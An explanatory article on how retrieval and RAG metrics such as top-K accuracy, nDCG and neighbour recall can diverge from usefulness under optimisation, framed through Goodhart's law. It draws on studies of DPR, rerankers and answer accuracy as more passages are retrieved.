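# When retrieval metrics become targets: Goodhart's law in search, recommendation and retrieval-augmented generation

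## How retrieval is scored, and how a score can fail as a target

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with searching a large collection for documents that help someone answer a question or do a task. Web search engines, library catalogues and services that recommend films or news all do this. In recent years, retrieval systems have also supplied text to language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a collection and gives them, along with a question, to a language model, which writes an answer.

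Builders of retrieval systems want the retrieved material to be useful, meaning that it helps the person or model receiving it do the task. Usefulness is slow and expensive to observe, because somebody has to watch people at work or grade finished answers. Builders therefore compute a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for usefulness, and adjust the system to raise it. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. How far the law applies to retrieval depends on how these systems work and what the scores count.

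### From a document to an answer

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions from its staff handbook, and an employee asks how much parental leave she gets. Before the chatbot can answer, a program must cut the handbook into passages, often called chunks, because the models used in the next step accept only a limited amount of text at once. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual limit for openly available models as 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and anything past the limit is dropped without warning. The program can cut the text at fixed lengths, with or without some overlap, or where the subject appears to change. Short chunks are precise but may separate a rule from its exception, while longer chunks keep the two together but include irrelevant text. In that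 benchmark, six models gained nothing from chunks longer than 32 tokens, but the test used short Italian passages, and a handbook full of long clauses could well give different results.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that gives it a position in space. The model's makers typically train it on questions paired with passages that answer them, and on "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't answer the question, so that a question ends up close to its answers. When the employee types her question, the model turns it into a vector, and the system looks for its nearest neighbours among the chunks. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and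 vectors at right angles score 0. The system can compare the question with every chunk if there are only a few thousand, but with millions it uses an approximate search, which checks only some of them and sometimes misses a close neighbour. The embedding model and the search together make up the retriever.

Since the embedding model processes questions and chunks separately, the company can compute every chunk's vector in advance. This makes retrieval fast but rather crude. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a more accurate model that scores each candidate together with the question and reorders the candidates. It is too slow to run on the whole collection, so it scores only the retriever's top few dozen or few hundred. The first K passages in the final order then go to the last component. In older question-answering systems, this is a reader, which marks the words in a passage that answer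 the question. In RAG, it is a generator, the language model that writes the answer from the passages.

If the retriever misses a passage, later stages of the system can't use it. Cirillo and colleagues go further and call correct retrieval a precondition for the system to function at all. This is close to true for questions about one company's leave policy, but too strong in general, since a generator may be able to answer from its training. The dependence on retrieval is a good reason to score the retriever separately, as most builders do, but that score measures the quality of the passages rather than the answer the employee wanted.

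### The answer key

Researchers score a retriever on a test collection, which contains documents, queries (also called "topics") and relevance judgements (also called "qrels"). Each judgement is a label that records how well a document matches a query. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) calls the ranked lists that a system returns for all the queries a "run". A metric turns the positions of the relevant documents in that run into a number.

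The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, who compared methods of indexing technical papers at Cranfield, in England, in the 1960s. Harman, in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, credits Cleverdon's second round of experiments with showing that automatic indexing was about as good as indexing by hand, and the Cranfield work in general with making shared test collections the way to compare systems. The design was attractive because it cost less. As *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) explains, it used a few expert assessors instead of a user study with a whole population of searchers.

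That saving rests on some large assumptions: that a document matching a query's topic is relevant to it, that the chosen queries represent what users need, and that the assessors have found all the relevant documents. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) adds that the method treats all relevant documents as equally desirable, treats the relevance of each as independent of the others, and assumes that the user's need stays fixed during the search. Independence is the easiest assumption to break. Five copies of the same good passage count as five relevant results, although a reader learns nothing from the last four. Because of these assumptions, the answer key recorded topical match instead of usefulness decades before anyone trained a neural network against it.

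Early collections held a few hundred to a few thousand documents, so people could judge every document for every query. This became impractical as collections grew. According to NIST's *About TREC*, the US standards agency NIST and the US Department of Defense started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to support large-scale testing of retrieval. The first round had two gigabytes of text and 50 topics. TREC relied on pooling, which Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) traces to a 1975 proposal. Every participating system contributes its top-ranked documents to a pool, assessors judge the pool, and scoring treats every document outside it as not relevant. If the participating systems are good and differ enough from one another, the pool should contain most of the relevant documents. But a later system that works on different principles may return relevant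 documents that are not in the pool, and its score will suffer because they are treated as not relevant.

### Five metrics on one list

For example, a query might have two relevant documents in the collection, and a system might return five results with those two at ranks 1 and 3.

In this example, a query has two relevant documents, and both appear in the first five results, one of them at rank 1. Top-K accuracy is the share of queries for which at least one of the first K results counts as a hit. A single query scores 1 or 0, and this one scores 1. Precision@K is the number of relevant results among the first K, divided by K, which here is 2/5, or 0.4. Recall@K is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first K, which here is 1 because both do. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, which here is also 1.

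The last metric, nDCG, divides the gain from each relevant result by log₂(rank + 1), so lower-ranked results count for less. In the version Cirillo and colleagues use, a document of grade r has a gain of 2^r − 1, so a relevant document (grade 1) has a gain of 1 and a highly relevant one (grade 2) has a gain of 3. With yes-or-no judgements, the relevant results at ranks 1 and 3 contribute 1/log₂2 = 1 and 1/log₂4 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The best possible order would put the two relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 1/log₂3 = 1.63. The nDCG is the actual total divided by the best one, or 1.5/1.63 = 0.92.

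A builder averages these values over all the queries. Two changes to the list show how differently the metrics behave:

| Metric | Relevant at ranks 1 and 3 | Relevant at ranks 4 and 5 | Relevant at rank 1, other one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision@5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Recall@5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

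Top-5 accuracy is the same in all three columns. A team that tunes for it has no reason to move good passages up the list, or to find the other relevant document once it has found one. Missing that document does no harm if either one answers the question alone, but if the answer needs a fact from each, the retrieved passages won't contain enough to answer it.

The answer key can distort the figures too. Suppose the document at rank 2 of the original list is relevant, but no earlier system had put it in the pool, so it was counted as irrelevant. The system has then put three relevant documents in the top three places, but it still gets a precision of 0.4 and an nDCG of 0.92.

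*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) compares a list that has its relevant documents at ranks 1 and 4 with a list that has them at ranks 2 and 3. The two lists have the same precision@5. Reciprocal rank is higher for the first list, 1.0 to 0.5, while precision@3 is higher for the second. Moffat argues that nobody can say which list is better without knowing what users find useful. He says a metric needs some connection to how people use results. Precision@5 suits someone who reads exactly five results, and reciprocal rank suits someone in a hurry who stops at the first correct result.

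Norbert Fuhr, another retrieval researcher, rejects this defence. He objects to computing reciprocal rank at all, because the score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result drops from rank 1 to rank 2, and by the same amount when a sole relevant result at rank 2 is lost altogether. Moffat replies that uneven steps are fine if something in the world justifies them, as the job market justifies uneven steps between professors' salaries. He seems right about the arithmetic, but his reply makes each metric only as good as its assumptions about the user. In RAG the "user" is a language model that receives all K passages at once, so assumptions about a hurried web searcher may fit it badly.

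### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

Often the point of scoring is to put systems in order, and then the natural question is whether two ways of scoring produce the same order. Kendall's tau answers it. Take every possible pair of systems and, assuming no ties, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

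Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If d is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, the share in the same order is 1 − d, so tau = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, and d = (1 − tau)/2. A tau of 0.9 means that the rankings disagree on 5% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they disagree on half, as two random orders would on average.

Five systems form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.8, wherever the swap occurs. A company that wants the best system loses nothing if the bottom two are swapped, but it chooses the wrong system if the top two are. A high tau is therefore less reassuring than it looks when the goal is to select the best system, as it is in optimisation.

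### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern seen in past data would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, describes the breakdowns as most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. It calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis.

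The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier and more sweeping than Goodhart's. He described a tendency for a relationship between two quantities to break down, so in some cases it may hold or weaken only a little.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea independently, and arguably before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the thing measured as well as to the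 measurement. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on it.

The idea has since spread well beyond banking and schools. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) includes a talk in which Justin Zobel applies it to retrieval research.

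### Four ways for a score and a goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds and note that these often occur together.

Any imperfect metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. The metric can be written as M = G + error, where G is the goal, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and a large error. A team that picks the retriever with the highest top-K accuracy out of forty gets a good one, but its hits probably include a larger share of unhelpful passages than usual. If G and the error both follow normal distributions with equal variance, one can expect half of the winner's lead over the average to come from G. The winner is still the best bet, but its expected gain is smaller than its score implies.

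That mild conclusion depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed. But if very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, and more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. Among the top values of M, the correlation between M and G then turns negative, and selecting more strongly for M makes the outcome worse. Over-optimisation means pushing a metric past the point where the outcome stops improving or gets worse. This result shows that it can happen even when nobody cheats and nothing in the world changes.

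In extremal Goodhart, selecting for very high scores picks out cases where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary passages, those that share more words with a question are more likely to answer it, but the passage with the greatest possible overlap just repeats the question. The relationship may fail because the formula used to describe it is too simple to fit outside the range of the data, or because the two quantities really do relate differently beyond some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

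Both of those can arise when someone only chooses among existing things, whereas causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes. Careful writers tend to write informative passages and give them clear headings, so an engineer who automatically adds a heading to every passage may raise the passages' quality scores without making any of them more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a similar example from the training of language models: if informative answers happen to be long, a model that learns to score answers by length will favour longer answers that are no better.

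Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. When website owners learn that a search engine ranks pages by how often they contain the searcher's words, some fill their pages with those words. This kind is the closest to Campbell's law, and it depends heavily on the setting. People who publish on the live web can respond to a metric every day, but a frozen test collection contains only documents written before anyone computed the metric. A metric may therefore pass every laboratory test and fail within months of release.

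None of the four kinds of failure guarantees that optimisation has done harm. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests then correlate less than before, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off. Similarly, evidence that a retrieval metric and usefulness have diverged does not show whether usefulness rose more slowly than the score, stood still, or fell.

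### Three failures that look alike

A score can go up without usefulness improving because the metric was poor from the start, because it was good until people optimised it, or because the system overfitted to one test set. A rising score without a gain in usefulness is therefore not enough to diagnose Goodhart's law.

A poor metric fails before anyone has put pressure on it. Some embedding models owe their reputation to benchmarks of sentence similarity, in which the main task is to spot near-duplicates. Cirillo and colleagues point out that such scores correlate only weakly with performance on BEIR, a benchmark of 18 retrieval tasks from fields such as medicine, finance and law. The reason is plain enough: a paraphrase shares most of its words with the original, whereas a passage that answers a question often does not. Anyone who chose a retriever by its sentence-similarity score would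 have chosen badly on the first day. (Performance on BEIR is itself a proxy, though a much closer one.)

Central banks chose their measures of money as targets because those measures had tracked national income well, but the relationship broke down afterwards. In retrieval, the sign of this failure is a score that tracks usefulness across systems that nobody has tuned for it, but tracks it less and less closely as tuning continues.

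A team that repeatedly adjusts its retriever on the same fifty queries will overfit, ending up with settings that suit those fifty, much as the pupils in Texarkana learned the items on one test. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting as an instance of the law, and formally it is one, because the proxy is the score on fifty queries and the goal is the same score on all the queries that users might send. It deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. Fresh queries expose overfitting at once, and BEIR serves partly for that purpose, since it tests models on tasks they weren't trained on. But fresh queries don't help when the metric counts the wrong thing. A retriever that has learned to return high-scoring passages of little use will do the same for new questions, and its score will stay high. Only a comparison with usefulness itself can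 reveal that, which means going back to the slow and expensive observation that the metric was meant to replace.

Question answering, reranking, grading by language models, web search, recommendation and the filtering of training text supply examples of all three.

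## Top-K accuracy in question answering

In question answering, it is fairly easy to compare a retrieval score with the outcome it stands for, because a grader only has to check whether the final answer is right. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a retriever built to find passages that answer factual questions, set the pattern for later work. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) reported both the retriever's top-K accuracy and the accuracy of the final answers.

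### How Dense Passage Retrieval learned

Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Most systems at the time searched such collections with BM25, a formula that ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 has trouble with a question like "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" if the passage that answers it uses the word "villain" instead of "bad guy". DPR was meant to avoid this problem by comparing meanings.

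It has two encoders, both based on the language model BERT. One turns questions into vectors of 768 numbers and the other does the same for passages. The similarity s(q, p) of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors. Each training example pairs a question q with one positive passage p⁺ and several negative passages p⁻, and training lowers the loss

L = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / ( exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻) ) ].

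The loss is close to zero when the positive passage scores far above all the negatives. The researchers processed 128 questions at a time, each with its own positive passage. For each question, they used the other 127 questions' positive passages as negatives, so most of the negatives did not have to be collected separately. They also added a hard negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Adding these hard negatives raised top-5 accuracy on their development questions from 55.8% to 65.8%.

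Three of their five datasets came with questions and answers but no marked passages. For those, the researchers used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string as the positive, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. They then counted a hit whenever one of the first K passages contained the answer. They therefore used the same string test to select much of the training data and to grade the results, which is mildly circular. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries for which people had marked the right passages, switching to positives chosen by string match lowered top-K accuracy by only about one point. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured that accuracy with the string test too. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) adopted the same rule, counting a passage as relevant if it contains the answer's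 sequence of tokens.

### Better retrieval did bring better answers

Karpukhin and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to a reader model, which scored each passage, and took the answer from the best-scoring one. They graded answers by exact match, the share of questions for which the extracted answer matches a reference answer after minor normalization. The table lists BM25's result first and DPR's second. DPR was trained separately on each dataset.

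| Dataset | Top-20 accuracy (%) | Top-100 accuracy (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 → 78.4 | 73.7 → 85.4 | 32.6 → 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 → 79.4 | 76.7 → 85.0 | 52.4 → 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 → 73.2 | 71.1 → 81.4 | 29.9 → 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 → 79.8 | 84.1 → 89.1 | 24.9 → 25.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 → 63.2 | 80.0 → 77.2 | 38.1 → 29.8 |

On all five datasets, the retriever with the higher top-20 accuracy also led to more correct answers. On SQuAD, BM25 scored higher on both measures, probably because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and reused its words. Karpukhin and colleagues also trained the retriever and reader together on Natural Questions, which gave an exact match of 39.8%, compared with 41.5% when they trained the two separately. On this evidence, a team that tuned for top-20 accuracy in 2020 would have improved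 its answers.

Gains in top-20 accuracy came with smaller gains in correct answers. On Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy rose by 19 points and the share of correct answers by 9. The corresponding gains were 18 and 5 points on WebQuestions, and 9 and 1 on CuratedTREC. Some of the loss happens in the reader, the component that extracts an answer from the retrieved passages. *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues, 2021) found that REALM, another system of that period, retrieved the answer string in its top five passages for about 63% of the questions in Natural Questions but answered only about 36% correctly. The paper attributes the gap to the reader, but some of those passages may have contained the string without answering the question.

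Smaller gains in top-k accuracy were less dependable. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system around the released models. They got nearly the same figures for DPR but much better ones for BM25. On TriviaQA, their BM25 reached a top-20 accuracy of 76.4%, which cut DPR's lead from about 12 points to 2.5. Yet BM25 led to more correct final answers, 58.8% compared with 57.5% for DPR.

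Ma and colleagues then combined the scores of the two retrievers. On Natural Questions, this raised top-20 accuracy from 79.5% to 82.7%, but exact match stayed at 41.2%. (The exact match test used a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions alone, so the figures come from slightly different systems.) On TriviaQA, the combination raised exact match by 1.6 points. A lead of ten or twenty points in top-20 accuracy was therefore a good sign that answers would improve, but a lead of two or three points was weak evidence. Teams tuning a retriever already in use usually see leads of the smaller size.

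### A hit on Charles Darwin

Abraham Lincoln and Charles Darwin were born on the same day. Suppose someone asks "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", the reference answer is "February 12, 1809", and the retriever returns this passage:

> Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury, England, on February 12, 1809, the fifth of six children of a wealthy doctor.

The passage counts as a hit because it contains the exact string, though it doesn't mention Lincoln. The question scores 1 even if no other passage in the top K gives his birth date. Exact match can hide the fault too, because it marks a reader model correct for copying the date from this passage. A person who checked the source would see the problem immediately.

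Coincidences like this one are rare for full dates and common for short answers. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives "South", "5,000" and "VH1" as answers that may turn up in many unrelated passages. Balachandran and colleagues list real cases from Natural Questions. In one, the question asks which president supported the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency, and the retrieved passage names Richard Nixon but doesn't help answer the question, because it is about his strategy for winning votes in the South.

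The string test can also count a correct passage as a miss. A passage saying that Lincoln was born on "12 February 1809" answers the question but counts as a miss unless someone has listed that form of the date as an alternative. Muthyam avoids both problems by counting a hit only if the passage comes from the paragraph for which the question was written. But this rule counts every other paragraph that answers the question as a miss.

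False hits matter little if they are equally common for every retriever, because they raise all the scores equally. They matter more once a team changes settings, because some settings produce more false hits than others.

### Raising the score without helping

The easiest setting to change is K. The first 20 passages are all among the first 100, so any question that counts as a hit at K = 20 also counts at K = 100, and the score can never fall as K grows. Chance adds to this. If each irrelevant passage has probability p of containing the answer string, and the passages are independent of one another, then the probability of at least one false hit among K of them is

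1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.5%, that comes to 2.5% for 5 passages, 9.5% for 20 and 39% for 100. The value of p is invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Balachandran and colleagues found the answer string in the first 5,000 passages for 99.2% of the questions in WebQuestions. No reader model of the time could have processed 5,000 passages, so that figure overstates how useful the retriever was.

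Longer passages have much the same effect, and the change is harder to notice because K stays where it was. Twenty passages of 100 words hold 2,000 words of text, while twenty passages of 500 words hold 10,000, so the answer string has five times as much text to turn up in. Some of the added hits are real, because short passages can lose an answer altogether: in Muthyam's test, cutting the text into 80-token passages and discarding very short leftovers destroyed the answer to 23 of 500 questions before any search had begun, against 3 of 500 with 140-token passages. Overlapping passages also protect answers that fall on a boundary. They put the same sentence into the collection twice as well, which gives the retriever two chances to find it. (Karpukhin and colleagues tried overlapping passages and saw no advantage.)

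Near-duplicates usually add little to top-K accuracy. If a collection holds four copies of a news report, their vectors are nearly the same, so usually all four get into the top K or none does. They raise precision@K much more, because it counts every copy. The copies take up places that other evidence could have had, but top-K accuracy doesn't fall as long as one of them contains the answer string. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, suggests giving repeats from the same source only a fraction of the credit.

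The cost of feeding passages to a generator rises with K times the passage length. At November 2025 prices, Dallaire puts the cost of GPT-5 input for 1,000 questions at $6.25 with ten 500-token passages per question and $18.75 with thirty. A company might gladly pay that for better answers, so it needs to know how raising K affects them.

### What happens to answers as K grows

The early experiments found little harm from retrieving more passages. Karpukhin and colleagues got their highest accuracy on Natural Questions, 41.5%, with 50 passages, and got 40.8% with only 10. Balachandran and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 180 and saw accuracy climb, with some levelling off after 120. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on TriviaQA kept improving with K. On Natural Questions, it peaked and then fell slightly with passages from DPR, but not with passages from BM25. This is probably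 because DPR's lower-ranked passages stay close to the topic, and such passages are the most apt to mislead.

Those readers processed each passage separately. A generator in a RAG system takes in all the passages as one long text, and with small models, adding passages can lower accuracy. Muthyam tested a small generator, FLAN-T5-base, on 500 questions with two to five passages each. As the number of passages increased, the hit rate rose from 72.6% to 77.8%, 80.7% and 83.4%, while exact match rose from 45.5% to 48.1% and then fell to 40.8% and 36.7%. Exact match was highest with three passages of 120 tokens. Five passages of that size delivered the answer to the generator most often, but exact match was much lower.

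Truncation may explain part of this apparent over-optimisation, and Muthyam mentions it as a possible cause. The generator's input was cut off at 512 tokens, and the average prompt with five passages was already 470 tokens long. The question came after the passages, so the cut may have removed it from the longest prompts. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in two specialist fields, with the best answers at three passages for materials science and five for research on adjuvants, and attributes the decline to distractors competing within the prompt.

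Larger models behave differently. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on novels, financial statements and academic papers of up to 128,000 tokens. One set of questions asked for a specific piece of information in the document, and another asked for information that wasn't there, so the correct response was to decline. GPT-4o graded the responses against reference answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses in each group.

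| Passages supplied | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, correct answers | 31.1 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 67.9 | 56.2 |
| Closed models, correct answers | 31.5 | 61.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 88.0 |
| Open models, correct refusals | 84.9 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 49.5 |
| Closed models, correct refusals | 83.7 | 71.6 | 64.3 | 55.6 | 52.7 | 58.4 |

The open models did best with 25 passages and lost 15 points when they received the whole document, while the closed models kept improving. Since the open models were all small, the difference probably has more to do with capacity than openness. Both groups also got worse at declining unanswerable questions. Top-K accuracy doesn't capture this decline, because a question with no answer in the collection can't produce a genuine hit at any K. For a staff-handbook chatbot, failing to decline could be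 the more serious problem, because an employee may act on an invented rule. If the chatbot had told her that the handbook doesn't cover her case, she could have asked someone.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) carried the test further, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered 50 questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. As the number of 256-token passages rose from 4 to 200, GPT-5 went from 58% correct to 78%, Sonnet 4.5 from 24% to 68%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 38% to 70%. None of the three lost accuracy at any step. Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful, but the gains of 20 to 44 points are much larger. Three open models, tested on 200 questions, also did better with 200 passages than with 10.

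For generators like these, the old worry that answer accuracy falls as K grows seems largely out of date, at least up to 200 passages. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) similarly argues that missing a critical piece of evidence often does more harm than including some mildly noisy text.

Top-K accuracy was still a poor guide to these questions, for a different reason. It was unsuitable from the start because it counts a retrieval as successful if any needed fact appears, and these questions need several. With ten passages, the retriever found at least one needed fact for 82% of the full set of 2,255 questions, but found all the needed facts for only 19%. With 100 passages, the figures were 100% and 71%. Top-K accuracy therefore left no room for improvement at K = 100, although 29% of the questions still lacked part of their evidence.

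Banerjee and colleagues also asked the models to cite the lines that supported each answer. The share of answers that were both correct and fully cited fell as K grew, from 34% to 22% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 12% for Sonnet 4.5. They attribute this to models being worse at identifying where an answer came from when given more text. That may be right, but the scoring probably accounts for some of the fall. A fact that the retriever missed has no line to cite, so a model can get full marks for citing only the facts that were retrieved. This is how GPT-5 could score 34% at K = 4, where all the needed facts had been retrieved for only 14% of the questions. As K grows, more of the facts are retrieved and the model has to cite more lines to pass. A fairer comparison would hold the required citations fixed.

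### When the search misses its nearest neighbours

Engineers also use the name recall@K for a measure of how much an approximate search misses. To compute it, they run an exact search as well and find the share of the true K nearest neighbours that the approximate search returned. Here it is called neighbour recall, because it counts nearest neighbours whether or not the passages are relevant.

Neighbour recall can differ completely from the share of relevant passages found. Suppose the only passage that answers a question is the third nearest to it. An approximate search that returns that passage, three other true neighbours and six passages from outside the true top ten has a neighbour recall of 0.4 but has found everything relevant. If the passage is instead the fortieth nearest, a perfect search for the top ten has a neighbour recall of 1 and finds nothing relevant. Neighbour recall measures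 how faithfully the search follows the embedding model, which is itself a proxy for relevance and may be wrong.

*ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, June 2026) tested how much neighbour recall affects the final answer. The experiment took the ten passages nearest to each question and replaced some of them with the next nearest. At a neighbour recall of 0.4, six of the ten were replaced. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then wrote answers from each set. Three of the datasets had reference answers written by people: HotpotQA, MS MARCO and PubMedQA, with 200 questions from each. As neighbour recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the answer with the reference token by token, changed by about 1% or less on all three, as did a language model's grade out of ten. The similarity of the whole answer to the reference varied by up to 5.1%.

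Dimitropoulos concludes that builders are spending computation on neighbour recall that makes little difference to users, because the replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the ones they displaced. Dimitropoulos proposes scoring a search by how much further away its results lie than the true neighbours. On that measure, the worst case lost only 6.9%. Using it as the target could save a lot of computation. Across five search algorithms returning 100 neighbours each, reaching 0.95 on neighbour recall took, on average, between 1.9 and 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on the distance-based score.

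One objection is that the answer measures were too coarse to detect harm. "Lincoln was born on February 12, 1809" and "Lincoln was born on February 12, 1819" differ in one digit, so a score based on text similarity will rate them as nearly identical although one is wrong. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), a study of a course-advice chatbot, found a similar weakness in a related measure. As K rose past ten, the answers became less faithful to the retrieved passages, but a relevance score based on the similarity of answer and question stayed flat. The study notes that a plausible but unsupported answer can still score highly. In the neighbour experiment, whole-answer similarity on HotpotQA was 3% below its starting value at a recall of 0.4 and 2% above it at 0.6. Dimitropoulos attributes the rise to chance differences in wording. If wording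 alone can move the score that far, a real loss of similar size could easily go unnoticed.

The language model's grades look too generous to answer the objection, even though a grader can detect a wrong date. Llama 3.1 8B averaged more than 9.1 out of 10 on HotpotQA at every level of recall. When Shim and colleagues tested the same model on HotpotQA questions with more distracting text around the evidence, GPT-4o marked about half of its answers correct. The difference in set-up accounts for some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it. If a grader gives most answers nine out of ten, its scores may barely fall when the answers get worse.

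The experiment also lacked a control in which Llama answered the same questions with no passages or with ten random ones. A sharp drop in scores would have made the flat line between recall 1.0 and 0.4 convincing, whereas scores still near nine out of ten would have made it uninformative, because the measures would barely depend on the passages. It also matters which six passages were removed. If the four nearest always stayed, they usually included the most likely source of the answer, and a real index that misses the nearest passage could do more damage at the same recall.

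Averages can hide that sort of damage. Dimitropoulos cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average neighbour recall gave answers of noticeably different quality, because some did very badly on a minority of hard questions. Swapping a passage for one almost equally close seems to do little harm on average, but a company that wants to save money by accepting a neighbour recall of 0.4 should first check its own questions with a stricter test, such as whether each answer states the right fact.

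## Reranking passages for relevance

A reranker scores each of the retriever's candidate passages together with the question, and the generator receives the few with the highest scores. Most rerankers are cross-encoders, models trained on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, though some builders prompt a general-purpose language model instead. Both order passages by relevance, as a proxy for whether the passages will help the generator write a correct answer.

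Reranking improves answers on average, but in some tests it made them worse even though it raised the relevance of the passages. When a reranker has to score thousands of candidates, relevance can also fall.

### When relevance rises and answers get worse

*Relevance Isn't All You Need* (LeVine and Varjavand, 2025) measured relevance and answer quality on the same system. The collection held 423 papers about AI, cut into chunks of 2,000 tokens. GPT-4 helped write 107 questions and reference answers from 13 of those papers, and people checked them. The other 410 papers were there to make the search harder. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-4 graded retrieval precision (the share of retrieved chunks it judged relevant) and answer similarity (how closely an answer matched the reference, from 0 to 5). LeVine and Varjavand ran every method ten times because a language model's output varies.

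LeVine and Varjavand tried a commercial cross-encoder from Cohere, and they also prompted GPT-4o to rank chunks by relevance. Both methods raised retrieval precision but lowered answer similarity compared with no reranking. They plot this trade-off without giving exact values, so it is hard to say how much a user would notice.

They then built a reranker that looks at more than relevance. GPT-4o scores each chunk from 0 to 10 for relevance and drops any chunk below 3. It scores the rest from 0 to 5 on each of five other qualities, and ranks them by

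final score = relevance + 0.5 × (depth + diversity of perspectives + clarity + authority + recency).

A chunk that scores 10 for relevance and 2 for each of the five other qualities gets a total of 15, so it ranks below a chunk that scores 6 for relevance and 4 for each of the others, which gets 16. The five other qualities can add up to 12.5 points, more than relevance can add. Even so, retrieval precision and answer similarity were both higher with this reranker than with no reranking. A slower version, in which GPT-4o first chose criteria and weights to suit each question, scored higher still on both.

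LeVine and Varjavand explain the result by the general principle that a system optimising one criterion tends to lose other things that matter. That may be true, but it doesn't identify what the generator was missing, and they didn't test the five qualities separately. A lack of recent passages seems an unlikely explanation when the questions are about how a particular model was trained. Repetition is more plausible, since several chunks of one paper can all be highly relevant and contain much the same information.

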